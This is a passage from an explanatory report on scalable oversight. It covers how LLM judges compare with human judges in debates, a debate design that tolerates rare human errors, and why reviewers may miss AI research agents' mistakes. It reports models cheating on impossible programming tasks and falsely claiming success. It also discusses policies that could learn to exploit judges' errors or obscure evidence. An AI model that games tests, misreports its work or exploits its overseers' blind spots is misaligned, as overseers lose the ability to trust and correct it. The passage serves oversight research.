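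GPT-4o judged debates correctly 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did, but it agreed with them on only 67.9% of the same claims. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on 58%, so κ, on the scale above, is only about 0.24. GPT-4o was often wrong about different claims than people were, so a policy that learned which false claims GPT-4o accepts would have learned relatively little about which ones these participants accept.

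Rahman and colleagues also gave the model judges personas based on the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. In debates, this raised accuracy to as much as 78.5% but left agreement with people about the same, at 66.1%. In consultancies, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. The extra accuracy removes errors that a policy could have exploited, as it does with models that pass the tests for replacing a rater.

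These experiments all used existing models that developers had trained to be fairly honest, and none trained the debaters or consultants on the judges' verdicts. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in an earlier study made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A policy trained on verdicts for long enough might get much better at obscuring evidence.

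### Tolerating errors in unknown places

Debate could also fail because people make systematic mistakes when they decide the points an argument rests on. One proposal is to design a debate that still works if such mistakes are rare, even when nobody knows where they are. The assumption is that people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some reference distribution μ.

One debater, the proponent, argues that a claim is true, and an opponent tries to refute it. The opponent may choose a rule *R* that marks certain questions, and may replace the human answers to all marked questions with anything it likes. The rule can mark only a small share of questions:

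$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[R(x) = 1\right] \le \varepsilon$$

In theory, if the debaters have unlimited ability, the proponent can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every permitted replacement. If people's real mistakes are within the limit, they are among those replacements, so they can't make a false claim win.

This requirement is so demanding that many true claims might be impossible to defend. With a reference set of a million questions and an ε of 1%, the opponent can replace 10,000 answers. If a claim depends on 50 of those questions and the opponent can choose the rule after seeing the claim, it can replace all 50 answers.

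The choice of reference distribution causes another problem. People might be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange questions that they nearly always get wrong. The assumption about their error rate would then hold for ordinary questions but be useless for the debate. Developers can record which questions trained debaters raise, but they still have to find out how often people answer those questions wrongly.

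The most serious objection is that measuring ε requires the right answers, and the method is meant for questions where nobody has them. Larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers, which gives a partial check. Another option is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it a little. But that finds the largest error rate at which the method still works, and people may err more often than that.

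Scripted annotators are well suited to testing half of this proposal. A researcher could hide errors in exactly 1% of a scripted annotator's answers and see whether the debate still reaches the truth. The other half, whether 1% is a realistic error rate, can only be tested with people.

### Why reviewers may miss an AI system's mistakes

Developers may increasingly ask AI agents to do the research that establishes whether the next generation of models is safe, where undetected errors would be especially harmful. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives four reasons why the agents' mistakes may be harder to catch than human researchers' mistakes, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

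Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Planted-bias experiments reproduce this mechanism well, except that their blind spots are known in advance, while a reviewer of real research learns of a blind spot only after somebody discovers the error.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that writes a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. That mistake is easy to correct once somebody thinks to check the file name. A scripted annotator modelled on mistakes that people already make, like the two-test rule for programs, does not include mistakes of this kind.

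Some arguments for the safety of a very advanced system may rely on concepts that people can't follow at all. A reviewer could then judge the work only by how it looks. Scripted annotators can't show how people would behave in that position. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers may offer a hint, since they tended to side with the model when the law became too difficult.

The fourth reason is that AI systems with the same training make related mistakes, as Goel and colleagues also found. Suppose ten research papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance is 20%. A reviewer who checked every paper and found no fault could still be far too confident that the model is safe.

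Such mistakes already happen, although the known ones are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from earlier in 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. They expect the problem to grow as agents take on work with no clear standard of success.

Developers might get around the reviewers' weaknesses with the kind of generalisation Burns and colleagues studied, training agents on tasks that people can judge and relying on good behaviour carrying over to tasks that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure whether it has carried over without being able to judge the harder tasks. Burns and colleagues could report that a student had recovered half the gap only because they had the correct labels. Without those labels, the supervisor might not be able to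 tell which of two students had learned the truth and which had learned the supervisor's opinions, and it would give the second better marks.
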